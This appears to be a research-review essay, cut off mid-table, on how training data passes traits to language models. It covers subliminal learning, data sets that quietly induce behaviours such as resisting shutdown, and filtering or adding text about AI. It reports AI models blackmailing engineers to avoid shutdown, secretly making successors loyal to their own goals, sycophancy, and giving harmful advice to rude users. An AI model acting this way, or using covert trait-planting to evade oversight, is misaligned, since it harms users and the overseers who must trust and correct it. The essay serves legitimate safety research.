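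Training on code alone can't separate the two explanations either. According to Google DeepMind's team, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote the replies in OLMo's fine-tuning data, presumably including the coding answers. Deleting examples by subject removes what these teachers wrote about politics or feelings but leaves their writing style in everything else. If that style is enough to pass on their habits, the signal is spread over nearly all the data. This is plausible given Google DeepMind's results, in which Gemini 3 Flash became confused about dates even without the prompts that mention dates.

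The team considered one version of this idea unlikely. Subliminal learning, in which a model acquires its teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to them, had worked mainly when teacher and student started from the same weights, and Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) weakens that argument. Tang and Yen trained two versions of one teacher, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal. They then fine-tuned students from other model families on each version's correct answers to ordinary science and reasoning questions. One student, Granite-4.1-8B, avoided harm in 52 percent of test scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher and in 28 percent after learning from the less cautious one.

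About 2 percent of the tokens in those answers were ones the other version of the teacher would not have chosen. When Tang and Yen excluded them from training, the gap shrank by 59 percent for Granite and by 29 percent for another student. The signal is concentrated in a few tokens, but those tokens occur within ordinary correct answers, so it would be hard to remove by deleting whole examples.

If the signal is spread across all the fine-tuning replies, the trait has a diffuse source in post-training. If fine-tuning only brings out an existing persona, the source is in the earlier training data, and these experiments can't show whether it is diffuse or concentrated there. A small body of text about AI could have formed the persona, and deleting fine-tuning examples would still fail to remove the trait.

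### A small adapter and a disputed result

Rosser and Lee call their setup a "speed-run", and it differs from real post-training. Ai2's own fine-tuned model scored above zero as an assistant 98 percent of the time, twice as often as theirs. They trained an adapter on 1 percent of the data, and training this light may be better at bringing out existing behavior than at teaching new behavior. If so, their results understate how effective deleting the responsible examples would be in a full training run.

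The tests were also too small to detect modest effects. If a behavior appears in about half of 100 answers, the measured rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the difference between two such models' rates has a standard error of about 7 points. The tests would therefore have missed a targeted deletion that did slightly better than a random one. The diffuse account predicts this kind of slight advantage when there are many small contributions.

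One reader attempted a quick replication of the bold-type result with Claude's help and got a different result. Removing bold type from the right part of the data reduced it in the model's answers, but the reader understood Rosser and Lee to have edited only the coding data. The replication also did not reproduce the original rise in the use of bold type, from 29 percent before fine-tuning to 96 percent after. With a chat format, the model used bold type in 69 percent of answers before fine-tuning. The reader cautioned that the test questions may have differed and that the replication could be wrong in subtle ways.

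If the 69 percent figure is right, it weakens the claim that editing the data doesn't work but supports the idea that most of the habit existed before fine-tuning.

In the same discussion, the researchers agreed that their work isn't relevant to filtering pretraining data. They made all their deletions after the model had learned from trillions of tokens of other text, so their results can't show what would happen if someone removed the sources of a persona before it formed.

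## Traits carried by data in which no single example shows them

Gemini's replies to unrelated prompts seem to have passed on its habits, which suggests that even ordinary coding answers can carry a teacher's trait without showing any sign of it. The clearest demonstration is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. Their teacher model wrote data such as lists of numbers, and a student trained on this data acquired the teacher's trait even though the researchers had filtered out any reference to it.

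### Cats in a list of numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the procedure with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

1. Give the teacher a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation) that tells it to love cats and think about them all the time.
2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
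3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the others.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on these replies, without the prompt about cats.
5. Ask the student 50 questions about its favorite animal, 100 times each.

The result depends on the animal. With a teacher that loved wolves, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 percent to 50.4 percent at the best adapter size. A love of dolphins didn't transfer at all. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used a million lists from a cat-loving teacher, and the student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the training settings. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect but found almost no transfer in one of the models tested.

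A favorite animal is narrower than a disposition, since all the test questions are about animals. But Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misaligned behavior, as Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*.

### Why one teacher's examples agree

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about this, which Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, summarize. A simplified version goes as follows. Teacher and student start with the same parameters, and the teacher's parameters have since moved by a small amount d, which gave it the trait. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each parameter. If the student takes one small step toward the teacher's output, with squared error as the loss, its parameters move in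 the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, even if the input has nothing to do with the trait. The overlap is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on its output for that input. The proof works only if the two models share a starting point, because J has to be the same table for both. If the student doesn't share that starting point, the two tables differ and the overlap can have either sign.

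The theorem covers a single step in which the student is given the teacher's full output. A list of numbers is only a sample of what the teacher might have written, so one list can push the student the wrong way by chance. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, measured the effect of this sampling. Their teacher's trait was a known vector added to the model's internal activity, and the student had to recover that vector. The student recovered it almost exactly from a few hundred lists when trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, but fell well short even with tens of thousands when trained only on the sampled tokens.

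Having the teacher answer the same prompts again helped as much as adding new prompts, so the extra examples seem to average out random variation rather than each supplying a different piece of the trait. If so, one large sample of the lists should work about as well as another, which is claim (b), redundancy.

### What in the numbers carries the trait

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the teacher's system prompt acts much like one fixed vector added to its internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. Removing the learned vector from the student cut the effect by more than half. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the teacher's vector to the original model didn't produce the preference, and students didn't acquire it from the numbers either.

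The signal can be very simple. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists. They then took lists from a model without the trait and replaced every number with a random draw at those frequencies. In three versions of Pythia-160M, a very small language model, the random lists preserved 40 to 92 percent of the transfer. The frequencies are a property of the whole data set, so no single list can show them.

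This doesn't hold for every model. In four OLMo models, the random lists kept only 5 to 36 percent of the transfer, and earlier studies of larger, instruction-tuned models found that shuffling the numbers across lists sharply reduced it.

The lists together can reveal the trait even though no single list shows it. Hu and colleagues searched for the system prompt that made the teacher's lists most probable, and in 18 of 20 runs the prompt they found named the right animal. GPT-5.4-mini proposed prompts after seeing sample lists and the scores of earlier attempts, but it never named the animal. The search resembles persona selection, with a prompt in place of a persona.

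### Where the effect fails

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a fragile artifact of training with adapters. It disappeared when they fine-tuned all of the model's weights. It also depended on the student seeing the same system prompt in training and testing. The rate for wolves fell from 50.4 to 12.9 percent when they left out the default prompt, which only tells the model that it is Qwen and a helpful assistant. A trait that depends on such a small part of the prompt is hardly a broad disposition. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights, but in a small model, Pythia-160M.

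They also found some transfer between models with different starting weights, training text and architectures, so a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary, though it usually makes a large difference. Among the Pythia students that favored the animal more than every control did, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model and 0.8 points when they differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data. In the small image networks that Brockers and colleagues studied, the output layers had to match, but the earlier layers didn't.

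Skills follow a similar pattern. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training on filtered text from a teacher that had learned to count letters improved a student built on the same model by 17 points in one setup and 32 in another. A student from another family, Nemotron, gained nothing, although it reached 81 percent accuracy when trained on letter counting directly.

This dependence on the model limits what number lists can show about human writing. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student strengthened the effect, which suggests that the cues rely on accidental connections inside a particular network. If a model's preference for cats makes it write 347 slightly more often, only a similar model can pick up that preference from the number. Human authors share no such connections with the models trained on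 their writing.

Prose may be different, because its cues can have a meaning that other models share. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model with a preference for a particular animal to paraphrase text without changing its content. Training on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for that animal by up to 19 points, and the preference also rose when the text expressed dislike of it. Related work found that traits can survive even heavy filtering of the training data.

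### Ordinary-looking data with side effects

Number lists look nothing like normal training data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for data sets that look normal but still give a model an unexpected trait. They chose eight behaviors, including resisting shutdown, answering like someone from the 19th century, and becoming distressed under criticism. Each data set had about 150 prompts with replies.

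The researchers used four methods to produce candidate data sets. In one, a language model wrote short descriptions of possible data sets, and an evolutionary search kept and altered the best ones. In another, reinforcement learning trained a model to rewrite the replies in real examples. The other two came from research on subliminal learning and used a teacher model with the trait either to write replies or to select existing ones. To score a candidate during the search, the researchers fine-tuned a small model on it and looked for the behavior.

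A stronger judge then rescored the 9,119 candidate data sets, and 6,575 (72 percent) still raised the behavior above its normal rate. One consists of everyday questions with nothing distressing in them, yet a model fine-tuned on it apologizes repeatedly when criticized. The 72 percent figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary data have side effects, because the search had favored data sets that induced the behavior. The rates were also often modest, and some effects didn't reappear when the researchers repeated the training.

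Unlike the number lists, most of these data sets also worked on other models. About 72 percent of the 6,575 induced the behavior in all five of the other models tested, which came from two model families.

Ye and colleagues tested how well readers could predict the effects by showing 64 of the data sets to machine learning researchers, who had to choose from the eight behaviors. In 63 percent of their answers, the 21 researchers who passed an attention check named a behavior that the data set did induce. Guessing would have scored 50 percent, since most data sets induced several of the eight. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86 percent. If only the intended behavior counts as correct, the researchers scored 21 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57 percent, and guessing would have scored 12.5 percent.

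A strong model can identify many of these traits from the text, and the cues are often faint but detectable. Three language models acting as auditors all failed to pick the intended behavior for 20 percent of the data sets in the full collection. Only 53 percent of these harder data sets worked on all five other models, compared with 84 percent of those that all three auditors got right. Even for the hardest data sets, the auditors' failure shows that the cues are difficult to recognize, not that they are spread evenly over the 150 examples.

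### Cues that agree and cues that cancel

These experiments show that many faint cues can together give a model a trait that no single example reveals. But the cues in subliminal learning come from one model with one consistent trait, whereas a corpus has millions of authors with different tendencies.

Suppose the odds that a model shows a trait start at 1 to 1,000, and each training example shifts the log-odds by 0.001 toward or away from the trait. Each shift changes the odds by a tenth of a percent, far too little to notice in a single example.

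| Examples | Share pointing toward the trait | Total shift in log-odds | Final probability of the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 10 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 52% | 0.4 | 0.15% |
| 1,000,000 | 52% | 40 | over 99.9% |

The first row is like a data set from a single teacher. Deleting any 1,000 of its examples leaves a shift of 9 and a probability of 89 percent, so even a perfect attribution method would have no particular examples to single out. The cues in the second row are just as numerous and strong, but they cancel out.

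The last two rows show that human authors wouldn't have to be unanimous. A slight majority has almost no effect in a small data set but determines the outcome in a large one. Chance doesn't produce the same result, because random imbalances grow only with the square root of the number of examples. If a million examples each pointed either way at random, the total shift would typically be about 1, not 40. The diffuse account therefore needs only a small shared tendency, which a corpus of billions of documents could amplify. One would have to measure whether people agree with each other slightly more than they quarrel, and a small tendency to quarrel would be amplified just as much.

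The example treats the cues as independent and equally strong, which real ones aren't. But generic training data do seem to contain weak cues in both directions. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) argue that most examples in a preference dataset have a small positive or negative correlation with any given behavior, even an unrelated one. For each example, they measured how much a system prompt describing the behavior increased a model's preference for the better reply over the worse one. Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring examples induced the behavior. One student model began to answer in Spanish, although the original data contained no Spanish. To get this effect, the researchers had to select examples whose weak cues agreed.

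There is little direct evidence about what happens when cues conflict. According to *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues found that mixing data from teachers with different biases inhibits subliminal learning, as the example would suggest. Cues for one trait can also strengthen a related one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied preferences for 30 colors and found that students often became more likely to name colors similar to the teacher's favorite, and that the gain for another color could exceed the gain for the favorite itself. So different authors' tendencies might not have to match exactly to add up.

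Pretraining on conflicting authors can also teach a model to write as each of them. The network that Andreas trained on the artificial encyclopedia learned to do this instead of blending the types of author into one. Opposed tendencies in human writing could therefore leave a model favoring no persona but still able to write as each. More consistent text, such as the replies of a single teacher or the chatbot text now on the web, could then make the model favor one of them.

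## Adding or filtering documents that describe AI systems and characters

Fine-tuning experiments start from a model that has already learned from the corpus, so to find out what one part of the corpus contributes, researchers have to change that part and pretrain again. Text about AI is an obvious choice because, under the concentrated account, it is the most likely source of an assistant's traits. Much of it is about machines that deceive people, seize power or refuse to shut down. If a model learns how AIs behave from such text and then writes as an AI, it may behave the same way. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, wrote about this possibility in 2025, calling it self-fulfilling misalignment.

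Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) note in *Teaching Claude Why* that AI models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic now attributes Claude Opus 4's blackmail mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and has tried to correct the behavior with further training. Even if that training worked, it wouldn't confirm this explanation, because new text can override behavior that came from somewhere else, as with the swapped fine-tuning replies.

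### Four versions of one corpus

Tice and colleagues tested the idea by pretraining. They compared four of their 6.9-billion-parameter models, which learned from different amounts of text about AI:

- The unfiltered model learned from ordinary web text.
- For the filtered model, they removed documents that a blocklist flagged and filled the gap with repeats of other documents.
- For the misaligned-AI model, they added about 1 percent of synthetic text in which AIs misbehave.
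- For the aligned-AI model, they added about 1 percent of synthetic text in which AIs behave well.

The blocklist flagged any document that contained a term like "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "RLHF", or that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". The researchers designed it to catch all 230 documents in a labelled sample that showed intelligent machines or other non-human beings in conflict with people, and accepted many false alarms. As a result, it flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, including many documents about software, biology or government.

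To measure misalignment, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a scenario in which an AI has two options, and the misaligned option would help it gain power, avoid shutdown or pursue some other goal. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either give the successor the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals.

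The synthetic documents are based on 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles, essays and podcasts. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook. The table shows the share of misaligned choices.

| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions (held out) | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
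| Misaligned-AI text added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned-AI text added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The last column is for models with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

### What filtering leaves behind

The filtering results partly support the diffuse account. With nearly all the writing about hostile AI filtered out, the model still chose the misaligned option in 31 percent of the article questions and 22 percent of the textbook questions. If those choices reflect a disposition, most of it on the article questions comes from something other than text about AI. The human characters throughout the corpus who cling to life or power are a plausible source.

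The flagged text had roughly three to five times the influence that its volume would suggest. If every document contributed equally, replacing 9.3 percent of them would have lowered the unfiltered model's rates by about 4 points, but the rates fell by 14 and 18 points. Some documents were flagged by mistake, so the text responsible is probably less than 9.3 percent of the corpus. This result falls between the two accounts, because the flagged text had more influence than an ordinary sample of the corpus would but was not most of the cause.

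The unfiltered model's 45 percent misalignment rate is close to the 50 percent that random guessing would give, so the model hardly preferred the aligned option. Always choosing the first option would also give 50 percent, because the researchers asked every question in both orders. The order affected the unfiltered model most, so part of its 45 percent may reflect indecision rather than a tendency to misbehave. The researchers trained only one model on each corpus, so they couldn't measure how much the rates vary by chance.

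Their personality tests fit the diffuse account better. They gave the base models standard multiple-choice questions about traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness, each introduced with a statement that the model is an AI. Those traits hardly differed between models trained on different synthetic text. Darker traits such as psychopathy differed more, but post-training removed most of these differences. Agreeableness resembles helpfulness or sycophancy more than a choice about designing a successor does. But none of the synthetic documents were written about agreeable AIs, so the test can't rule out that such documents would have changed agreeableness.

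The filtered model scored higher on the darker traits than the unfiltered one, and its scores were closer to those expected from random guessing. Tice and colleagues suspect that the filtered model had learned little about how an AI should behave. Removing text about AI therefore seems to remove bad examples but also leave the role of an AI less clearly defined.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* includes another filtering experiment that measured values. The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. For one model, they removed documents that a classifier rated as harmful, which made up about 5.5 percent of the tokens. They used moral dilemmas to rank 16 values by how strongly each model favored them, and learning and creativity ranked highest in both the filtered and unfiltered models. Filtering works better for removing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues, whom Tice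 and colleagues cite, showed in 2025 that it can leave a model ignorant of chosen technical subjects.

### Documents written to match the test

Adding text about aligned AI had the largest effect. It lowered the odds of a misaligned choice on the article questions by a factor of eight in the base model and about five after post-training. Hubinger had imagined that writing about AI might shift the odds by a factor of four, and expected post-training to far outweigh the difference. This post-training did not, perhaps because its safety examples were mostly about users' harmful requests rather than AIs that deceive people or seek power.

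One percent of a corpus can strongly influence a trait, but this 1 percent was very different from ordinary web text. For each article question, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation, chooses the aligned option and explains why it rejected the other. The same number of news reports and novels would cover a much wider range of situations and seldom explain an AI's choice.

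The results on the held-out questions only partly address this objection. The model did almost as well on them, so it hadn't merely memorized answers. But a single language model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about the same kinds of risk. The misaligned-AI text raised the rate by 6 points on the article questions but didn't raise it on the held-out textbook questions.

Tice and colleagues also added 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The stories contained about 880 million tokens, more than the matched documents used at the same stage of training, but reduced misaligned choices far less. The researchers acknowledge that the main reason may be the close match between those documents and the questions, and they add that most of the words in the stories go to plot and scenery.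 Both explanations suggest that the drop from 45 to 9 percent overstates the influence of natural text about AI. The filtering experiment is a better guide to that influence because it removed text that people had actually written.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested how far the effect extends beyond such questions. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, and trained two copies of it on 230,000 of the aligned-AI or misaligned-AI documents. A third copy did not receive this training. They then put all three through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

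On the multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. In five of seven tests of chat behavior, the model trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs behaved similarly. In one of the other two, the model trained on bad examples behaved better. Both models did at least as well as the one trained on neither kind of document, and in two tests they did substantially better. On agentic tasks, the three models had similar averages.

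OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment failures, whether the stories end well or badly, makes a model more aware of them, which may help it learn good behavior from later training. This conflicts with the simple version of self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model copies the AIs it has read about. In the table above, the model trained on extra text about misaligned AI likewise chose the misaligned option less often after post-training than the unfiltered model did.

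### When the model reads the documents

The same documents can have different effects at different points in training. When Tice and colleagues added aligned-AI text only during midtraining, the last 10 percent of base-model training, the base model's rate of misaligned choices fell to 6 percent, compared with 9 percent when they spread about ten times as much synthetic text over the whole of training. Misaligned-AI text also had a much larger effect when added late, raising the rate to 67 percent.

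The results were less clear after post-training. Without the instruction to be harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned option 35 percent of the time. The model given aligned-AI text throughout did so 13 percent of the time, and the model given it in midtraining did so 24 percent. A third model, given the text in an extra billion tokens of training after midtraining, did so 15 percent. The researchers conclude that adding the text late provides most of the benefit, but by this measure adding it in midtraining provided only about half.

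*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found an advantage in adding value judgments to the training data early. The researchers had a language model write short first-person comments that judge a document by a list of principles, and inserted them into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. A model that saw the comments from the start chose fewer risky options in moral dilemmas that its training had not covered, doing 19 percentage points better than a model that saw them only at the end. Adding the comments only at the end was enough to make the model resist attempts to trick it into answering harmful requests.

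The two studies may disagree because they used different tests. Late in training, a model can learn how AIs act in scenarios that closely resemble the test questions, but it may need longer exposure to apply principles to unfamiliar dilemmas. The advantage of early exposure was only 4 points in a smaller model trained on 100 billion tokens, and it depended on fine-tuning data written in the same persona.

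The comments were a small, identifiable part of the training text, as the concentrated account requires, making up only 0.55 percent of it. But they appeared in documents on many subjects, which may be part of why they worked, since comments on only harmful or only benign documents had weaker effects.

### How much fine-tuning it takes to override them

Training on additional documents seems to matter most when later training leaves a question open. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on documents about different sets of values, then gave both the same fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values as a result.

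Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how easily fine-tuning can override the effect of such documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One version of their model was trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and another was trained on text about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both were then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive lead to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and the profit model chose profit 92 percent of the time.

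The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favored the opposite motive. The charter model's rate of following the charter fell to 13 percent, and the profit model's rate of choosing profit fell to 46 percent. The mixture of personas described earlier would behave this way, since the relative weights of a rule-follower and a profit-seeker change only on examples the two would answer differently. The result supports Hubinger's view that post-training swamps the prior, at least where it includes such examples.

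The charter model endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before but no longer followed it. Researchers who measure a trait by asking a model about its values could therefore miss a large change in its behavior.

Baines and colleagues also tested compliance with two of the charter's rules that the fine-tuning examples never showed. In their largest model, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 percent. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two rules without giving examples of AIs following them. Descriptions of good AI behavior may therefore influence a model less than the matched documents of Tice and colleagues, which show an AI making a choice.

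### Human characters who resemble the Assistant

All these experiments changed text about AIs, but an assistant can also pick up traits from stories about humans. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one human character advises another. In 100 of the stories (1.7 percent), the adviser is helpful until the other character is insulting, and then gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone.

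The researchers then had another model play a user who asks for advice on everyday matters such as cooking or home repairs. The fine-tuned assistant gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations when this user became rude, and in none when the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9 percent.

The assistant also picked up unstated preferences. In one set of stories, an adviser gives good advice about spreadsheets, but with body language that suggests a dislike of them. After training on these stories, the model Kimi K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 16 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent after neutral stories and 66 percent after stories whose advisers seemed to enjoy spreadsheets. The preference extended to logic puzzles, which weren't in the stories. Because the stories never state the preference,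 this is an example of claim (c), that a model infers a trait from general patterns.

To find out which characters most influence the assistant, the researchers gave helpful and dismissive characters different quirks. When told not to do something, one type started talking about bees and the other about crows. The assistant picked up the helpful characters' quirk in about 50 percent of test conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10 percent. The pattern reversed when a system prompt made the assistant dismissive.

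In another test, the characters differed only in their university, which the stories revealed through details such as a branded cup. Although nobody had trained the assistant to identify with a university, it adopted quirks from characters with ties to universities like Yale 50 percent of the time and from those with ties to less prestigious ones 22 percent of the time.

In preliminary experiments, stories about AIs did not influence the Assistant significantly more than stories about humans. If this holds for pretraining, a blocklist of AI terms would miss much of the text that shapes the Assistant, including depictions of helpful experts in novels, advice columns and forum threads. Such broad influence is close to what the diffuse account describes.

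The 100 harmful stories seem to favor the concentrated account because so few were enough, but they taught only one narrow response to one trigger. They also made up 1.7 percent of a small fine-tuning set, and would be a far smaller share of a pretraining corpus. Some simple triggered habits survived when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary chat data, but the characters' quirks transferred much more weakly to a base model trained on a mixture more like a pretraining corpus.

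*Story Imprinting* suggests that the results may conflict with the persona selection model, because stories about other people are not evidence about who the Assistant is. In the earlier formula, the stories seem to change how helpful characters behave (the t terms) rather than how likely the Assistant is to be a helpful character (the w terms). The reversal under a system prompt supports this interpretation, since it shows that the model had learned both quirks and linked each to a type of character. This change in behavior is consistent with the formula but not with the idea that fine-tuning leaves each persona's behavior mostly unchanged.

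### Wording and animal welfare

Wording can also influence a model's stance. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) studied ten features of writing about animals. For each feature, they wrote 100 pairs of short passages on the same topics, one with the feature and one without. In one pair, one passage mentions a "moral duty" to free trapped animals from ventilation shafts, and the other mentions a "protocol" to free them. They fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, separately on each set of 100 passages. They then measured how much more probability each model gave to pro-welfare answers than to alternatives with nearly the same vocabulary.

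Seven features strengthened the smaller model's preference for pro-welfare answers, compared with matching passages that lacked them. Certainty, moral vocabulary and emotion words strengthened it most. Hedging and concrete sensory detail weakened the preference, and writing in the first person made no clear difference. Nine of the ten effects had the same direction in the larger model, though only six were statistically significant.

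Brazilek and Dunn conclude that text has to assert a position to pass it on. This conclusion fits their results for passages with moral vocabulary, but not for passages that differ in how certain they sound. In one of these, sensors either "conclusively" detect a trapped animal or give only preliminary signs of one. Neither version takes a position on animal welfare, yet the confident passages led to a stronger pro-welfare preference. A confident tone may therefore have its own effects, and text on any subject can have a confident tone.

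Many of the features also helped preserve a stance rather than create one. In the smaller model, only three of the seven strengthening features made the preference stronger than it was before fine-tuning. For the other four, including certainty, passages with the feature left the preference no stronger than before, and passages without it left it weaker still. The significance tests account for random variation between training runs but not for the choice of passages, so a different 100 passages might give different results.

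*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) used synthetic documents to teach models compassion for animals. But a base model may favor animal welfare without them. Before any fine-tuning, both of Brazilek and Dunn's models preferred the pro-welfare answer on 48 of the 50 test questions. Ordinary pretraining had apparently given them this preference, unless the pro-welfare answers were just the more natural way to finish the text.

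## When sycophancy appears during training

If a trait comes from the pretraining corpus, a model should show at least some of it before post-training begins. Researchers can test this because developers of open models often release checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive points in training. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for sycophancy, starting from a disagreement about whether base models show it at all.

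In 2022, Perez and colleagues gave models a short biography of a user who held some opinion, followed by a question about that opinion. Large pretrained models already tended to agree with the user, and reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. Perez and colleagues gave essentially the diffuse account, suggesting that the tendency was to be expected because the web contains many conversations between people with similar views, for example on Reddit.

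The following year, nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's base models and found that they sided with the user only slightly more than half the time. Only some of the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users. The original result had seemed odd to nostalgebraist, since a base model has little reason to expect that a character called "Assistant" shares the user's opinions. Readers suggested that differences in scoring or prompt wording might explain the conflicting results, but nostalgebraist tried both changes and neither had much effect.

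### Three models and three tests

*Don't Blame The Preferences* follows three open models through each stage of training, using three tests:

- SycEval asks questions about mathematics and medicine, then objects to the answers in four increasingly forceful steps. The score is how often the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one.
- The opinion test is the one by Perez and colleagues. A score of 50 percent is neutral.
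- ELEPHANT asks for personal advice. The score reflects how often the model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
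| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After SFT, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92 percent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. On the opinion test, the 92 percent figure somewhat overstates how much of the tilt was present after SFT, because the neutral score is 50 rather than zero. Measured from 50, Tülu 3's tilt after SFT was 83 percent of its tilt after preference training. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the common view that preference training is the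 main cause of sycophancy.

SFT is part of post-training, though, so the diffuse account depends more on the base models' scores, and those conflict across tests. On opinions, the base models' tilt toward the user was about half as large as the final models'. On personal advice, SFT added 27 to 35 points. On SycEval, the base models scored higher than any of their later versions in the table. Base models also produced more malformed answers, which the researchers filtered out, so the base scores are less certain than the others.

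SmolLM3's SycEval score fell from 65.9 percent in the base model to 24.5 percent after midtraining, then rose to 53.4 percent after SFT. SFT may have revived the old habit or taught a new one, so high scores in the base model and after SFT don't show that the habit persisted in between.

The largest late increase came from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, not from SFT or preference training. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points during this stage, the last in its training. This somewhat supports the view that reinforcement learning causes sycophancy, although Tülu 3 also went through such a stage and its agreement rose by only 1.5 points.

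The researchers also found a direction in each model's activity that separates answers agreeing with a user from answers disagreeing, and measured how strongly samples of the training data activated it. SFT and preference data had similar average activation, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT datasets, and these often contained invented personas and words like "glad" and "pleased".

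Pretraining text scored lowest, and almost none of the 3,000 to 4,000 pretraining documents sampled for each model were among the highest-scoring examples. This doesn't refute the diffuse account, which doesn't require any document to be strongly sycophantic, but it doesn't show a general tendency toward agreement either. Web pages also differ from chat replies in format, which could affect the scores. For OLMo 3, it is doubtful that the direction measures sycophancy well, because strengthening it raised the sycophancy of the model's open-ended answers by only 0.8 points out of 100.

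The origin of the SFT data also complicates calling SFT the source. Other companies' models generated much of that data after going through preference training, so human approval could have shaped the examples before anyone used them for SFT.

### How a flip rate mixes influence and firmness

Most of these tests measure the flip rate, which is how often a model changes its answer. Yao and colleagues point out that the flip rate depends on both firmness, which is how far the model's own answer is ahead before the user suggests another, and push, which is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. They measure both in log-odds, so a lead of 1 means the model's answer is about 2.7 times as probable as the suggested one. The answer flips to the suggested one only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

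Suppose a base model and the assistant made from it both answer five questions correctly. A user then claims that a particular wrong answer is right, either in the original prompt or after the model has answered.

| Model | Leads on the five questions | Where the claim appears | Push | Answers that flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
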